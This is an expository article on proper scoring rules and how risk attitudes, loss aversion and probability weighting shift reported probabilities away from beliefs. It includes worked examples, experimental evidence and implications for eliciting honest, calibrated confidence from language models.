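# Proper scoring rules, risk attitudes and honest confidence from AI models

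## What a proper scoring rule is and where it assumes risk neutrality

A proper scoring rule is a formula that rewards a stated probability so that people do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Meteorologists developed such rules to grade weather forecasts, and economists use them to pay people for revealing their beliefs. AI researchers have begun to use them to train language models to state how likely their answers are to be right. The rules guarantee that honesty is the best strategy only if the reporter is risk neutral, which means they care about the expected payment and not about how widely it might vary.

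The formula is needed because beliefs are private. Anyone who asks for a probability sees only the reported number and, later, the outcome. A single outcome rarely shows whether the report was sincere. For example, rain after a 30% forecast hardly proves that the forecaster was insincere. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, trace efforts to turn experts' knowledge into probability distributions back to the 1960s and conclude that statisticians still lack tools they would use routinely. A language model will give a probability whenever a prompt asks for one. Researchers call that number verbalized confidence, and what else about the model it matches is an open question for each model.

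The meteorologist Glenn Brier took up the problem in 1950. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), he was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the property in 1956. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) credits the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and notes that the general idea already appears in a 1952 paper by I. J. Good.

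### Definitions and two standard scores

Suppose an event either happens (x = 1) or does not (x = 0). The reporter's belief p is the probability they assign to the event, and the report r is the probability they state. A scoring rule S(r, x) turns the report and the outcome into a number of points or a payment. In Gneiting and Raftery's convention, higher scores are better. Under that convention, a rule is proper if its expected value, calculated with p, is highest when r = p, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Much of the recent literature, including Waghmare and Ziegel, reverses the sign and treats the score as a penalty to minimize.

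Two strictly proper rules turn up constantly. The quadratic score, or Brier score, is

S(r, x) = 1 − (r − x)²

and the logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened: log r if the event occurs, log(1 − r) if it does not. A report of 0.8 earns 0.96 quadratic points if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms) the same report earns −0.22 or −1.61. The quadratic score always stays between 0 and 1, while the logarithmic score has no floor, so a report of 0 for something that then happens scores minus infinity.

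Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. For example, a rule might give a report of r a score of r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. A reporter with belief 0.75 then expects 0.625 from saying 0.75 and 0.75 from saying 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. A rule that gives 1 point when the outcome the report rated likelier occurs is proper but not strictly proper. An honest report maximizes the expected score, but at belief 0.75 a report of 0.6 or 0.9 does just as well, so a reader can learn from the report only which side of one half the belief is on.

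The proof that the quadratic score is strictly proper takes three lines. The expected score of report r under belief p is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]
= 1 − p + 2pr − r²
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)²

The part 1 − p(1 − p) depends only on the belief. The report affects only the last term, which is zero at r = p and negative everywhere else. Misreporting therefore lowers the expected score by exactly (p − r)². A report that is off by 0.25 lowers it by 0.0625 points, and one that is off by 0.05 lowers it by only 0.0025. Under the logarithmic score, the corresponding reduction is p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

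### Savage's representation

In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that such rules all have the same construction. Take any convex function G of the probability, meaning one whose graph curves upward like a hanging chain, and pay

S(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r)(x − r)

where G′(r) is the slope of G at the report. Every rule built this way is proper, and strictly proper if G has no straight stretches. Conversely, apart from some technical conditions that Gneiting and Raftery spell out, every proper rule has this form for some convex G.

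*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends picturing a scoring rule by drawing the curve G over the interval from 0 to 1, with a tangent at the report. The tangent's height at 1 is the payment if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the payment if it does not. The quadratic score comes from G(r) = 1 − r(1 − r). At r = 0.4, this curve has height 0.76 and slope −0.2, so the tangent has height 0.64 at 1 and 0.84 at 0, which are the quadratic scores for a report of 0.4.

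The same drawing shows why honest reporting maximizes expected payment. For a reporter with belief p, the expected payment from reporting r is the height at p of the tangent drawn at r. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the expected payment can't exceed the curve's height at p, and reporting r = p achieves that height. For any other report, the vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent is the expected payment lost by misreporting.

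### The step that needs risk neutrality

Both arguments start from the assumption that the reporter wants to maximize the average of the two possible payments, weighted by p and 1 − p. This assumption is the first line of the three-line proof, and it enters the drawing when we read a value off a straight line at the point p. Liu and Saona (2026) point out in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* that the classic theory characterized proper rules under this same assumption.

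To describe other reporters, economists use a utility function u, a function of the payment whose expected value the reporter maximizes. The goal becomes

p·u(S(r, 1)) + (1 − p)·u(S(r, 0))

If u is a straight line, nothing changes. If u bends down, so that each extra unit of payment adds less than the one before, the reporter is risk averse and values a gamble at less than its expected payment. If u bends up, the reporter is risk seeking and values a gamble at more than its expected payment. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure payment that the reporter values as much as the gamble, so it measures all these attitudes in money.

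Liu and Saona illustrate the problem with an investor who asks an analyst how likely a project is to succeed and pays 100 times the quadratic score. The analyst believes the probability is 0.75. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. The difference in expected payment is 6.25, or 100(p − r)², where p is the analyst's belief and r is the report. A risk-neutral analyst therefore prefers to report 0.75, but a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers to report 0.5 because it avoids the risk of receiving only 43.75.

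Exponential utility, u(z) = (1 − e^(−θz))/θ, is a convenient way to calculate how risk averse the analyst must be to prefer the flat 75 to the honest report. The single parameter θ sets the risk attitude at every level of payment. A positive θ is risk averse, a negative θ is risk seeking, and the limit at zero is risk neutral. The certainty equivalent of a gamble Z is −(1/θ) log E[e^(−θZ)], where E is the expected value. For the analyst, the honest report is worth a sure 78.7 at θ = 0.01 and a sure 67.1 at θ = 0.05, and the preference switches to the flat 75 at about θ = 0.023. At θ = −0.01 the honest gamble is worth 83.4, more than its average. These values of θ apply to payments that run up to 100. Multiplying every payment by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying θ by ten, so the size of the stakes matters as much as the reporter's risk attitude.

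Risk aversion can lead the analyst to misreport even when it is too weak to make 0.5 better than the honest report. At θ = 0.01, the analyst still prefers the honest report of 0.75 to the sure 75, but prefers a report of 0.7 to both. A report of 0.7 pays 91 or 51, and the formula values it at 79.4. Moving from 0.75 to 0.7 lowers the expected payment by only 0.25 and narrows the gap between the two payments from 50 to 40. The loss in expected payment grows with the square of the error, so small misreports lose very little, and even a mild dislike of spread is enough to make one worthwhile.

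### Honesty and calibration

A report is honest if it equals the forecaster's belief. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Gneiting and Raftery describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so nobody can judge it from the forecaster's state of mind alone.

Honesty and calibration can each occur without the other. A doctor who sincerely gives 90% to diagnoses that prove right 60% of the time is honest but badly calibrated. A forecaster who sets aside today's satellite images and reports the historical frequency of rain for the date is calibrated, more or less by construction, but isn't reporting their own sharper belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for language models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. A model may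 sincerely report miscalibrated beliefs. It may also state probabilities that differ from the ones that govern its decisions, for instance because later training has distorted how it talks about confidence.

That second possibility presupposes that a model has beliefs. A model's belief can be defined as the probability that best explains its choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such a probability exists. They gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then fitted one hidden number per case and checked how well it predicted responses they had held back. For the most capable models, it predicted them well, and a single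 stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. For weak models, the stated probability predicted responses much less well. The study used one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts, so the result may not extend to long tasks.

Other evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence helps predict its choices but leaves out something they depend on. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models chose whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail, and their choices were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured confidence both by asking the model and by using the probabilities it gave to its possible answers. In all four models tested, each measure helped predict when the model would decline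 to answer, even after accounting for the other.

Risk attitudes make it harder to infer beliefs from bets, because an observer who sees only the bets can't tell whether a model declined one out of risk aversion or because it had a low degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before acting when the prompt presented the action as a bet, even though the payoffs implied the same threshold as under other wordings. They note that risk aversion could explain this.

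### What it means to pay a language model

A human analyst receives money, but "payment" for a language model can mean three different things, and risk neutrality requires something different in each case.

The score can be a reward in training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state a confidence with each answer and gave it 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the confidence and that result. The model can't spend this reward. An algorithm uses it to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Risk neutrality is then a property of the algorithm. It holds if the updates push toward the highest average reward and fails if some step makes the spread of rewards also matter. The average is taken over real outcomes, not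 the model's own beliefs, so the reward directly favors calibration, which leads to honesty only if the model's beliefs and reports change together.

A scoring rule can also be stated in a prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state the confidence above which the model should answer and the penalty for a wrong answer. In the version that Moon (2026) studied in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, abstaining earns t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. A model that maximizes expected points answers when its confidence that its answer is right exceeds t. A model that behaved as if it had square-root utility would need confidence above √t, which is 0.87 when t is 0.75. Here risk neutrality describes how the model responds to an instruction, and it presupposes that the model responds to the stated numbers, which the small open models in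 Moon's main experiments barely did.

Finally, someone could promise a model real resources. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a basic version, in which a prompt offers the model money, or computing power to spend on tasks it likes, in return for something verifiable. Whether the model is risk neutral would then depend on its own preferences over those resources, if it has any. Yamin and colleagues consider it hard to justify assuming any particular utility function for a model, and hard to make an incentive credible to a model in a simulation. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes making such promises credible by having AI companies publish when they intend to be honest with their models, though a model could suspect that the company had faked the published record too. If the model thinks the promise is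 equally likely to be genuine whatever it reports and whatever happens, its doubt weakens the incentive but doesn't change the best report. But if it trusts promises of large sums less than promises of small ones, the best report changes, even for a risk-neutral model.

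## How risk aversion and risk seeking shift the best report

A reporter who isn't risk neutral still has a best report, which can be calculated from their belief and utility function. The calculation gives the direction and size of the misreport and shows how both depend on the scoring rule and the size of the payments. It assumes that the reporter maximizes expected utility, weighting each outcome by their actual belief. Loss aversion and probability weighting need separate treatment.

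### The condition for the best report

Under the quadratic score, raising the report r slightly raises the payment if the event happens, at the rate 2(1 − r), and lowers it if the event doesn't happen, at the rate 2r. How much the reporter cares about each change depends on the marginal utility u′, the value of a little extra payment at the level they already receive. At the best report, the expected gain and the expected loss balance:

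p · u′(S(r, 1)) · 2(1 − r) = (1 − p) · u′(S(r, 0)) · 2r

Rearranging gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S(r, 1)) / u′(S(r, 0))

The odds of the best report equal the odds of the belief multiplied by the ratio of the marginal utilities in the two outcomes. For a risk-neutral reporter, this ratio is always 1, so the best report is the belief.

Risk aversion pulls reports toward one half, and risk seeking pushes them toward 0 or 1. If the belief is above one half, any report above one half pays more if the event happens than if it doesn't. A risk-averse reporter values extra money less where they already receive more, so the ratio is below 1 and the best report has lower odds than the belief. The best report still stays above one half, because a report of one half pays the same in both outcomes. The ratio there is 1, and the condition holds only if the belief is also one half. A risk-seeking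 reporter values extra money more where they already receive more, so the ratio is above 1 and the best report moves toward 1. The same reasoning applies in reverse to beliefs below one half.

The same condition holds for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. In Savage's construction, raising the report r changes the payment at the rate (1 − r)G″(r) if the event happens and −rG″(r) if it doesn't, where G″ is the second derivative of the convex function that defines the rule. G″ cancels from both sides of the condition, so the rules differ only in the payments at which the reporter evaluates marginal utility. Risk aversion moves the best report toward the one that pays the same in both outcomes, which is one half under the quadratic and logarithmic scores.

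### Exponential utility and the quadratic score

Exponential utility turns the condition into a formula. Its marginal utility at payment z is e^(−θz), so the ratio of marginal utilities depends only on the gap between the two payments. Under the quadratic score, this gap is

[1 − (1 − r)²] − [1 − r²] = 2r − 1

Taking logarithms, and writing logit r for the log-odds log(r/(1 − r)), gives

logit r = logit p − θ(2r − 1)

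The best report r appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to solve for it numerically, but a solution is easy to check. If p = 0.8, the log-odds of p are 1.39. At θ = 2, the best report is about 0.67, because its log-odds of 0.71 and the correction θ(2r − 1) of 0.68 add up to 1.39. At θ = −1, the best report is about 0.90.

Strong risk seeking changes the picture in kind. Rewrite the formula as

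logit p = logit r + θ(2r − 1)

If the right side always rises with r, each belief has exactly one solution. The slope of the right side is 1/(r(1 − r)) + 2θ, which is smallest at r = 1/2, where it equals 4 + 2θ, so it is positive everywhere when θ is above −2. Below −2, beliefs near one half have three solutions, and the middle one is worse than the reports around it. At θ = −3, a reporter with a belief of exactly one half is indifferent between reporting about 0.07 and about 0.93, and prefers either to 0.5. Moving the belief from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the report from about 0.07 to about 0.93, and the reporter never states anything in between. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, likewise notes that a solution of the first-order condition is always a maximum for a risk-averse reporter, but that for a risk-seeking one the utility function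 must also satisfy a restriction.

### The logarithmic score and temperature scaling

Under the logarithmic score, the gap between the two payments is log r − log(1 − r), which is logit r itself. The condition becomes logit r = logit p − θ logit r, or

logit r = logit p / (1 + θ)

*Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) derives an equivalent formula with an extra factor for the size of the payments. With p = 0.8 and θ = 1, the log-odds halve, so the odds fall from 4 to 2 and the report is 0.67. At θ = −0.5, the log-odds double and the report is 0.94.

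The same formula appears in machine learning as temperature scaling, a common method of recalibration. It divides a model's log-odds by a single number, the temperature, which researchers choose to fit questions with known answers. A reporter with exponential utility and a logarithmic score does the same thing to their own belief, with a temperature of 1 + θ. If their beliefs are perfectly calibrated, their reports will look underconfident when they are risk averse and overconfident when they are risk seeking, and temperature scaling can correct either error exactly. Someone who sees only the reports and the outcomes therefore can't tell a risk-averse reporter with calibrated beliefs from a risk-neutral reporter whose beliefs are underconfident. If they knew θ, they could recover the reporter's belief by multiplying the log-odds of the report by 1 + θ.

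The formula stops working when θ reaches −1. The reporter's utility from a score of log r is then, apart from a constant, e^(log r), or r. They behave as though the rule gave a score of r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't, which is the improper rule that rewards exaggeration, and they report 1 for every belief above one half. The possibility of an infinitely bad score doesn't stop them, because their utility function curves upward so strongly that such a score lowers their utility by only a finite amount. Any θ below −1 gives the same reports. Under the quadratic score, by contrast, even strong risk seeking leaves the best report short of complete certainty.

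### Why the two rules distort differently

In both formulas, the report's log-odds differ from the belief's by θ times the gap between the two payments. As the report approaches 0 or 1, this gap grows linearly to at most 1 under the quadratic score but without limit under the logarithmic score.

Near one half, the logarithmic gap is about twice the quadratic gap, so a given θ has about twice the effect. The table uses values of θ that cancel this difference, so the two rules agree for moderate beliefs and the table shows where they disagree.

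| Belief | Quadratic, θ = 2 | Logarithmic, θ = 1 | Quadratic, θ = −1 | Logarithmic, θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.996 | 0.9999 |

A risk-averse reporter who sees a 1% chance of being wrong states a 6% chance under the quadratic score and a 9% chance under the logarithmic score. A risk seeker with the same belief states a 0.4% chance under the quadratic score and about a 0.01% chance under the logarithmic score.

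Which rule distorts reports less overall depends on how the person paying sets the scale. Bickel argued for a scale on which the two rules pay equal amounts for a correct report of certainty and equal amounts for a report of one half. If these amounts are 1 and 0, the gap is 4(2r − 1) under the quadratic score and 1.44 logit r under the logarithmic one. The logarithmic gap is smaller for reports between one half and about 0.90. At θ = 1, for example, a belief of 0.8 leads to a report of 0.64 under the logarithmic score and 0.61 under the quadratic. The order reverses only for extreme beliefs, such as 0.999, which leads to a report of 0.94 under the logarithmic score and 0.96 under the quadratic. Bickel concluded that risk aversion affects the logarithmic score least in most situations, which is perhaps surprising for a rule with no limit on losses. This conclusion is reasonable for ordinary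 forecasts but weaker for rare disasters, or for a model that is right 99.9% of the time, because the probabilities that matter there are extreme.

### From special cases to general results

Winkler and Murphy published the first calculations of this kind in 1970. As Bickel reports, they applied quadratic and exponential utility functions to the quadratic score and found that risk-seeking reporters shift their reports toward 0 or 1, while risk-averse reporters shift theirs toward equal probabilities. A year later they worked out a case with a quadratic utility function in which a reporter whose belief is 0.9 should report 0.64.

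Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller generalized these examples in a theorem. It covers any smooth, strictly proper rule that treats an event and its complement alike, and any strictly concave utility function. For any belief strictly between one half and 1, the best report lies strictly between one half and the belief, and greater risk aversion brings it closer to one half. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, proved a similar result and added that risk seekers always report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

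The theorem also shows that the best report of a risk-averse reporter always rises with the belief. Different beliefs therefore lead to different reports, and in principle the report still identifies the belief. But risk aversion moves these reports closer together, so in practice rounding or small errors can destroy much of the information. Under exponential utility and the quadratic score, the slope of the report as a function of the belief is 2/(2 + θ) at one half. At θ = 10, the slope is one sixth, and all beliefs from 0.3 to 0.7 lead to reports between 0.46 and 0.54. If the reporter rounds to the nearest 10%, these reports all become 50%. Even without rounding, an error of 0.02 in the report corresponds to an error of about 0.12 in the belief.

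### More than two outcomes

With more than two possible outcomes, the best report is each outcome's probability multiplied by the marginal utility in that outcome, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller proved, under further technical conditions, that if the reporter thinks one outcome is more likely than another, the best report ranks them in the same order but understates the ratio of their probabilities.

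A probability can move past the equal share, not just toward it. In one of their examples, the beliefs are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, the score is logarithmic and θ = 1. The best report is then proportional to the square roots of the beliefs, which gives 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51. The middle probability rises from below one third to above it because the other two outcomes gain what the likeliest one loses.

The reported probability of an event can also depend on how the question divides up the alternatives. Suppose the same reporter believes one outcome has probability 1/2 and two others have probability 1/4 each. If asked only whether the first outcome will happen, they honestly report 0.5. If asked for all three probabilities, they report 0.41 for the first outcome and 0.29 for each of the others. A risk-neutral reporter would report 0.5 for the first outcome in both cases.

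These distortions can mislead someone who acts on the reports. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller imagine a firm that asks a forecaster about a project that may succeed to varying degrees. Suppose the project can succeed fully, succeed partly or fail, and both kinds of success are worth the same to the firm. A forecaster who thinks the three outcomes equally likely reports that belief accurately, giving a one-third chance of failure. If the same forecaster instead rules out partial success and puts the chance of failure at 0.32, the logarithmic score with θ = 1 leads them to report about 0.41. The firm might then approve the project in the first case and reject it in the second, even though the forecaster was slightly more optimistic in the second. This reversal can't happen with only two outcomes, because the report then always rises with the belief.

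### Reading experiments that used scoring rules

Economists often use proper scoring rules to find out what players in a game expect their opponents to do. In 2002, Nyarko and Schotter used the quadratic score for this while people repeatedly played games with two moves each. The players' stated beliefs were extreme and swung widely from round to round, and players chose the best move given their stated belief about 75% of the time. In 2009, Palfrey and Wang showed sequences of play from those games to new participants and paid them to predict the next move, under the quadratic score, the logarithmic score or an improper linear rule. Reports were most spread out under the linear rule and seemed better calibrated under the two proper ones.

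Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest that the proper rules may have produced well-calibrated reports without making them more honest. In their explanation, people overreact to recent moves and hold beliefs even more extreme than the ones they state, but risk aversion pulls their reports back toward one half. Good calibration would then come from two errors that offset each other. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller also point out that the linear rule elicits honest reports from someone with logarithmic utility, because a payment of r is worth log r to that person, who therefore faces the logarithmic score in terms of utility. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't establish that the participants were risk averse. But without evidence on risk attitudes, researchers can't tell from the spread or calibration of the reports which rule brought out the real beliefs.

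### How the size of the payments matters

An obvious remedy is to pay less. A smooth utility function is nearly linear over a small enough range of payments, so a reporter who stands to win or lose only small amounts should behave almost as if they were risk neutral. Under exponential utility, multiplying every payment by b has the same effect as multiplying θ by b. For θ = 2 and p = 0.8, cutting the quadratic payments to a tenth moves the best report from 0.67 to 0.78.

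Bickel used this relationship to argue that the problem is usually minor. Under the logarithmic score with two outcomes, the distortion stays below 0.03 as long as the multiplier b is less than about 14% of the reporter's risk tolerance (1/θ). For someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000, that limit is about $1,400, far more than most experiments pay.

However, smaller payments don't always reduce the distortion. The result for exponential utility depends on constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that the reporter's attitude to a gamble of fixed size is the same at every level of payment. Square-root utility has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that attitudes stay the same when all the payments are scaled by the same factor. With square-root utility over the payment alone, a belief of 0.8 leads to a quadratic-score report of 0.74 whether the top prize is a cent or a million dollars,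 because the scale cancels from the ratio of marginal utilities. If relative risk aversion falls as payments rise, smaller payments make the distortion worse.

Armantier and Treich reconcile this with the magnification argument. If the reporter adds the payment to existing wealth and values the total, shrinking the payments toward zero does eventually restore honesty, provided the slope of the utility function at that wealth is finite. But the distortion may grow before it shrinks. The magnification argument also fails for a reporter who considers each payment in isolation and whose utility function is infinitely steep at zero, like the square root.

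Adding a flat fee to every payment can reduce the distortion even when cutting payments doesn't. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller showed that the fee helps if absolute risk aversion falls as payments rise, and makes no difference under exponential utility. With square-root utility, adding a fixed 10 to a quadratic score that runs from 0 to 1 moves the best report for a belief of 0.8 from 0.74 to just under 0.80. The fee doesn't change the expected monetary loss from misreporting, but each report costs the payer more.

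Small payments also weaken the incentive to report honestly. Under a quadratic score multiplied by b, reporting r instead of the true belief p lowers the expected payment by b(p − r)². Suppose that sounding confident is worth k to the reporter for each unit by which the report rises. A risk-neutral reporter would then state p + k/(2b), as long as this is below 1, so cutting the payments to a tenth makes the exaggeration ten times larger. With k = 0.02 and a belief of 0.8, the wish to sound confident adds 0.01 to the report at full payment (b = 1) and 0.10 at a tenth of it. Risk aversion alone, with θ = 0.5, lowers the report by about 0.04 at full payment and by about 0.005 at a tenth. Lower payments therefore reduce the error from risk aversion but increase the error from every other motive, including the wish to avoid the effort of thinking.

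### Evidence on payment size

Armantier and Treich tested how people respond to payment size in an experiment with current and former university students in Burkina Faso. The experiment used 30 events that depended on the roll of two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, participants picked one of 149 pairs of payments generated by a quadratic score, and each pair corresponded to a stated probability. One group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a month's starting salary for a graduate. A third group received a fixed fee and made hypothetical choices with the larger amounts.

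Because the dice fixed the true probabilities, Armantier and Treich could estimate a curve relating reports to probabilities and measure its slope where the two agree. Honest reports would give a slope of 1. For the simplest events, the slope was 0.74 at ordinary pay and 0.29 at tenfold pay. The curves crossed the line of honest reports close to one half, as the theory predicts for risk-averse reporters. With hypothetical pay, the slope was 0.90, the closest to 1, but the reports were noisier, and participants more often ranked the probabilities in the wrong order. Armantier and Treich suggest that researchers willing to accept more noise for less bias might prefer not to pay for accuracy.

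By the formula 2/(2 + θ), the slope of 0.74 at ordinary pay implies θ = 0.72 when the top payment counts as one unit. If pay rises tenfold, constant relative risk aversion would leave the slope at 0.74, while constant absolute risk aversion would multiply θ by ten and lower the slope to 0.22. The measured slope of 0.29 is between the two but much closer to the second, which fits Armantier and Treich's conclusion that relative risk aversion rose with the payments.

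The same calculation gives the participants a risk tolerance of around $12, far below the $10,000 in Bickel's example. That is too low to come from a utility function over a person's total wealth, since people that risk-averse would turn down almost any large gamble. So either people judge small payments in isolation, or something besides the curvature of utility flattens their reports.

Another result of the experiment supports the second possibility. Some events were as probable as the simple ones, but their probabilities were harder to work out because they depended on the sum of the two dice. At ordinary pay, the slope was about 0.49 for these events, compared with 0.74 for the simple ones. Expected utility theory predicts no difference, because the probabilities and payments were the same. Armantier and Treich suggest that participants treated the harder probabilities as ambiguous and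 disliked the ambiguity. Whatever the cause, a value of θ estimated from simple dice events would not fully correct the same person's reports about harder ones.

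## Loss aversion, probability weighting and a stake in the outcome

Expected utility theory also fails to explain how often people report exactly 50%. Risk aversion moves a report toward 50%, but the report reaches 50% only if the belief is 50%. Yet in a 2009 experiment by Offerman and colleagues with 93 people, about 15% of reports were exactly 50%, whereas honest reporting would have produced 5%. Loss aversion and probability weighting can both produce this pattern. A reporter who gains or loses from the event itself has a further reason to misreport, even if they maximize expected utility.

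### Loss aversion and reports of exactly one half

In a model that Offerman and Palley published in 2016, people compare each payment with the amount they expected to receive. A shortfall of one unit hurts λ times as much as a surplus of one unit pleases, and λ is above 1 for anyone who is loss averse. The expected amount E, which serves as the reference point, is the level at which possible gains and losses balance. In the simplest version of the model, a gamble that pays a with probability p and a smaller amount b otherwise has the reference point that solves

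p(a − E) = λ(1 − p)(E − b)

which gives

E = [p·a + λ(1 − p)·b] / [p + λ(1 − p)]

The reporter chooses the report with the highest E, which is an ordinary average except that it divides the odds of the better outcome by λ. If the belief p is above one half, the best report under the quadratic score therefore has odds of p/(λ(1 − p)), as long as that is above 1. Otherwise, the best report is exactly one half.

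Offerman and Palley took λ = 2.4 as a typical value from earlier studies. For a belief of 0.7, an honest report pays 0.91 or 0.51 and has a reference point of 0.71. A report of 0.6 raises the reference point to 0.74, and a report of 0.5 pays 0.75 whatever the outcome. Every belief from 0.29 to 0.71 leads to a report of 0.5. For stronger beliefs, the report lies between the belief and 0.5, so a belief of 0.9 leads to a report of 0.79.

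Even someone who knows λ exactly cannot tell which of these beliefs led to a report of 0.5. Paying less doesn't help either. Multiplying every payment by the same number, or adding a flat fee, changes E in the same way for every report, so the best report stays the same.

Offerman and Palley's remedy is to shrink the losses by measuring each payment relative to the sure payment for a report of one half and dividing the negative amounts by a number L. For a report r above one half, the score is 1 − 4(1 − r)² if the event happens and (1 − 4r²)/L if it doesn't. In the simple version of the model, setting L equal to λ makes honest reporting the best strategy. Their full model adds probability weighting and declining sensitivity to larger gains and losses, and typical values then give L = 3.7.

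They tested the remedy on 183 students at the University of Amsterdam. In each of 20 rounds, participants stated the chance that a random whole number from 0 to 100 would fall between 0 and a given limit. One round, chosen at random, determined their pay. Under the ordinary quadratic score, participants could earn between €3 and €15, or a sure €12 by reporting 50%. Three groups had a fixed L. In a fourth group, each person first chose among 12 coin-flip gambles, and that choice set their L.

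| Rule | Participants | Reports of exactly 50% | Reports of exactly 50% when the true chance was close to 45% or 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quadratic score (L = 1) | 45 | 39.8% | 62.2% |
| L = 1.5 | 42 | 23.5% | 39.3% |
| L = 3.7 | 46 | 10.1% | 22.8% |
| Individual L | 50 | 16.0% | 24.0% |

With L = 3.7, average reports almost matched the true probabilities across the whole range. Both fixed corrections roughly halved the average error. The individual correction did no better than the fixed ones, perhaps because a single choice among gambles measures loss aversion too crudely.

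The steady fall in 50% reports suggests that many of them were a response to the payments. Some people also say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know, so the payments can't fully explain these reports. Even with L = 3.7, the share of 50% reports was twice the 5% that honest reporting would give. The correction also distorts reports from people who aren't loss averse. With L = 3.7, a risk-neutral reporter with a belief of 0.6 would report 0.85.

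### Probability weighting

People also tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and moderate and large ones as smaller. Rank-dependent utility theory describes this with a weighting function w. If the better of two outcomes has probability p, it gets the decision weight w(p) and the worse one gets 1 − w(p). In the function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains in 1992, probabilities of 0.05, 0.8 and 0.95 get weights of 0.13, 0.61 and 0.79.

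Loss aversion in the simple model above has the same effect as the probability weighting function p/(p + λ(1 − p)). We therefore can't tell from reports under a quadratic score whether loss aversion or probability weighting produced them.

*Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) explains why ordinary proper rules fail for such reporters. Someone with a belief of 0.6 might consider reporting one half. Raising that report slightly would add as much to the payment if the event happens as it would subtract if the event doesn't. The event would then be the better outcome, but Tversky and Kahneman's function gives its probability of 0.6 a weight of only 0.47. Because this is below one half, the change isn't worthwhile. Lowering the report would make the event not happening the better outcome, and its probability of 0.4 gets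 a weight of only 0.37, so that change is even worse. The person therefore reports one half, and would do the same with any belief from about 0.35 to 0.65.

Reports bunch at the point where the two payments are equal, because the ranking of the outcomes switches there and the weights jump. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2018), in *On proper scoring rules and cumulative prospect theory*, showed that this point need not be one half. If the payments are equal at a report of 0.75, reports bunch there.

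A comonotonic rule avoids the switch by paying more for one outcome than for the other, whatever the report. To make the quadratic score comonotonic, Kothiyal and colleagues add 1 to the payment if the event happens, so the reporter receives 2 − (1 − r)² if it happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. The rule is still proper because the extra 1 doesn't depend on the report. If utility is linear, the best report is now w(p) for every belief. Beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6, which both led to a report of 0.5, now lead to reports of 0.37 and 0.47.

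The report still differs from the belief, but each belief now leads to a different report. Kothiyal and colleagues therefore look for an event with a known probability, such as a series of coin flips, for which the person gives the same report. They use that probability as their estimate of the belief, so they don't need to measure the utility function or the weighting function. The method assumes that people treat the two events alike, which the participants in Armantier and Treich's dice experiment in Burkina Faso didn't always do.

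Comonotonic rules also have practical drawbacks. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so no fixed bonus can keep its two payments in the same order for every report. With more than two outcomes, Carvalho and colleagues give each outcome its own non-overlapping range of payments. The person paying then can't promise that a completely wrong forecast earns nothing, because the payment depends heavily on which outcome occurs.

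A tailored rule applies the inverse of the reporter's utility function to a proper score, so that the utility of the payments is a proper score. An expected utility maximizer then reports honestly, but in 2015 Carvalho proved that reporters with rank-dependent utility state decision weights instead of their beliefs. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, someone who believes an event has probability 0.8 reports 0.61 if all the payments are gains and 0.74 if they are all losses, because people weight probabilities differently for losses. Calling the score a penalty instead of a reward, which makes no difference to a risk-neutral reporter, could therefore change the report.

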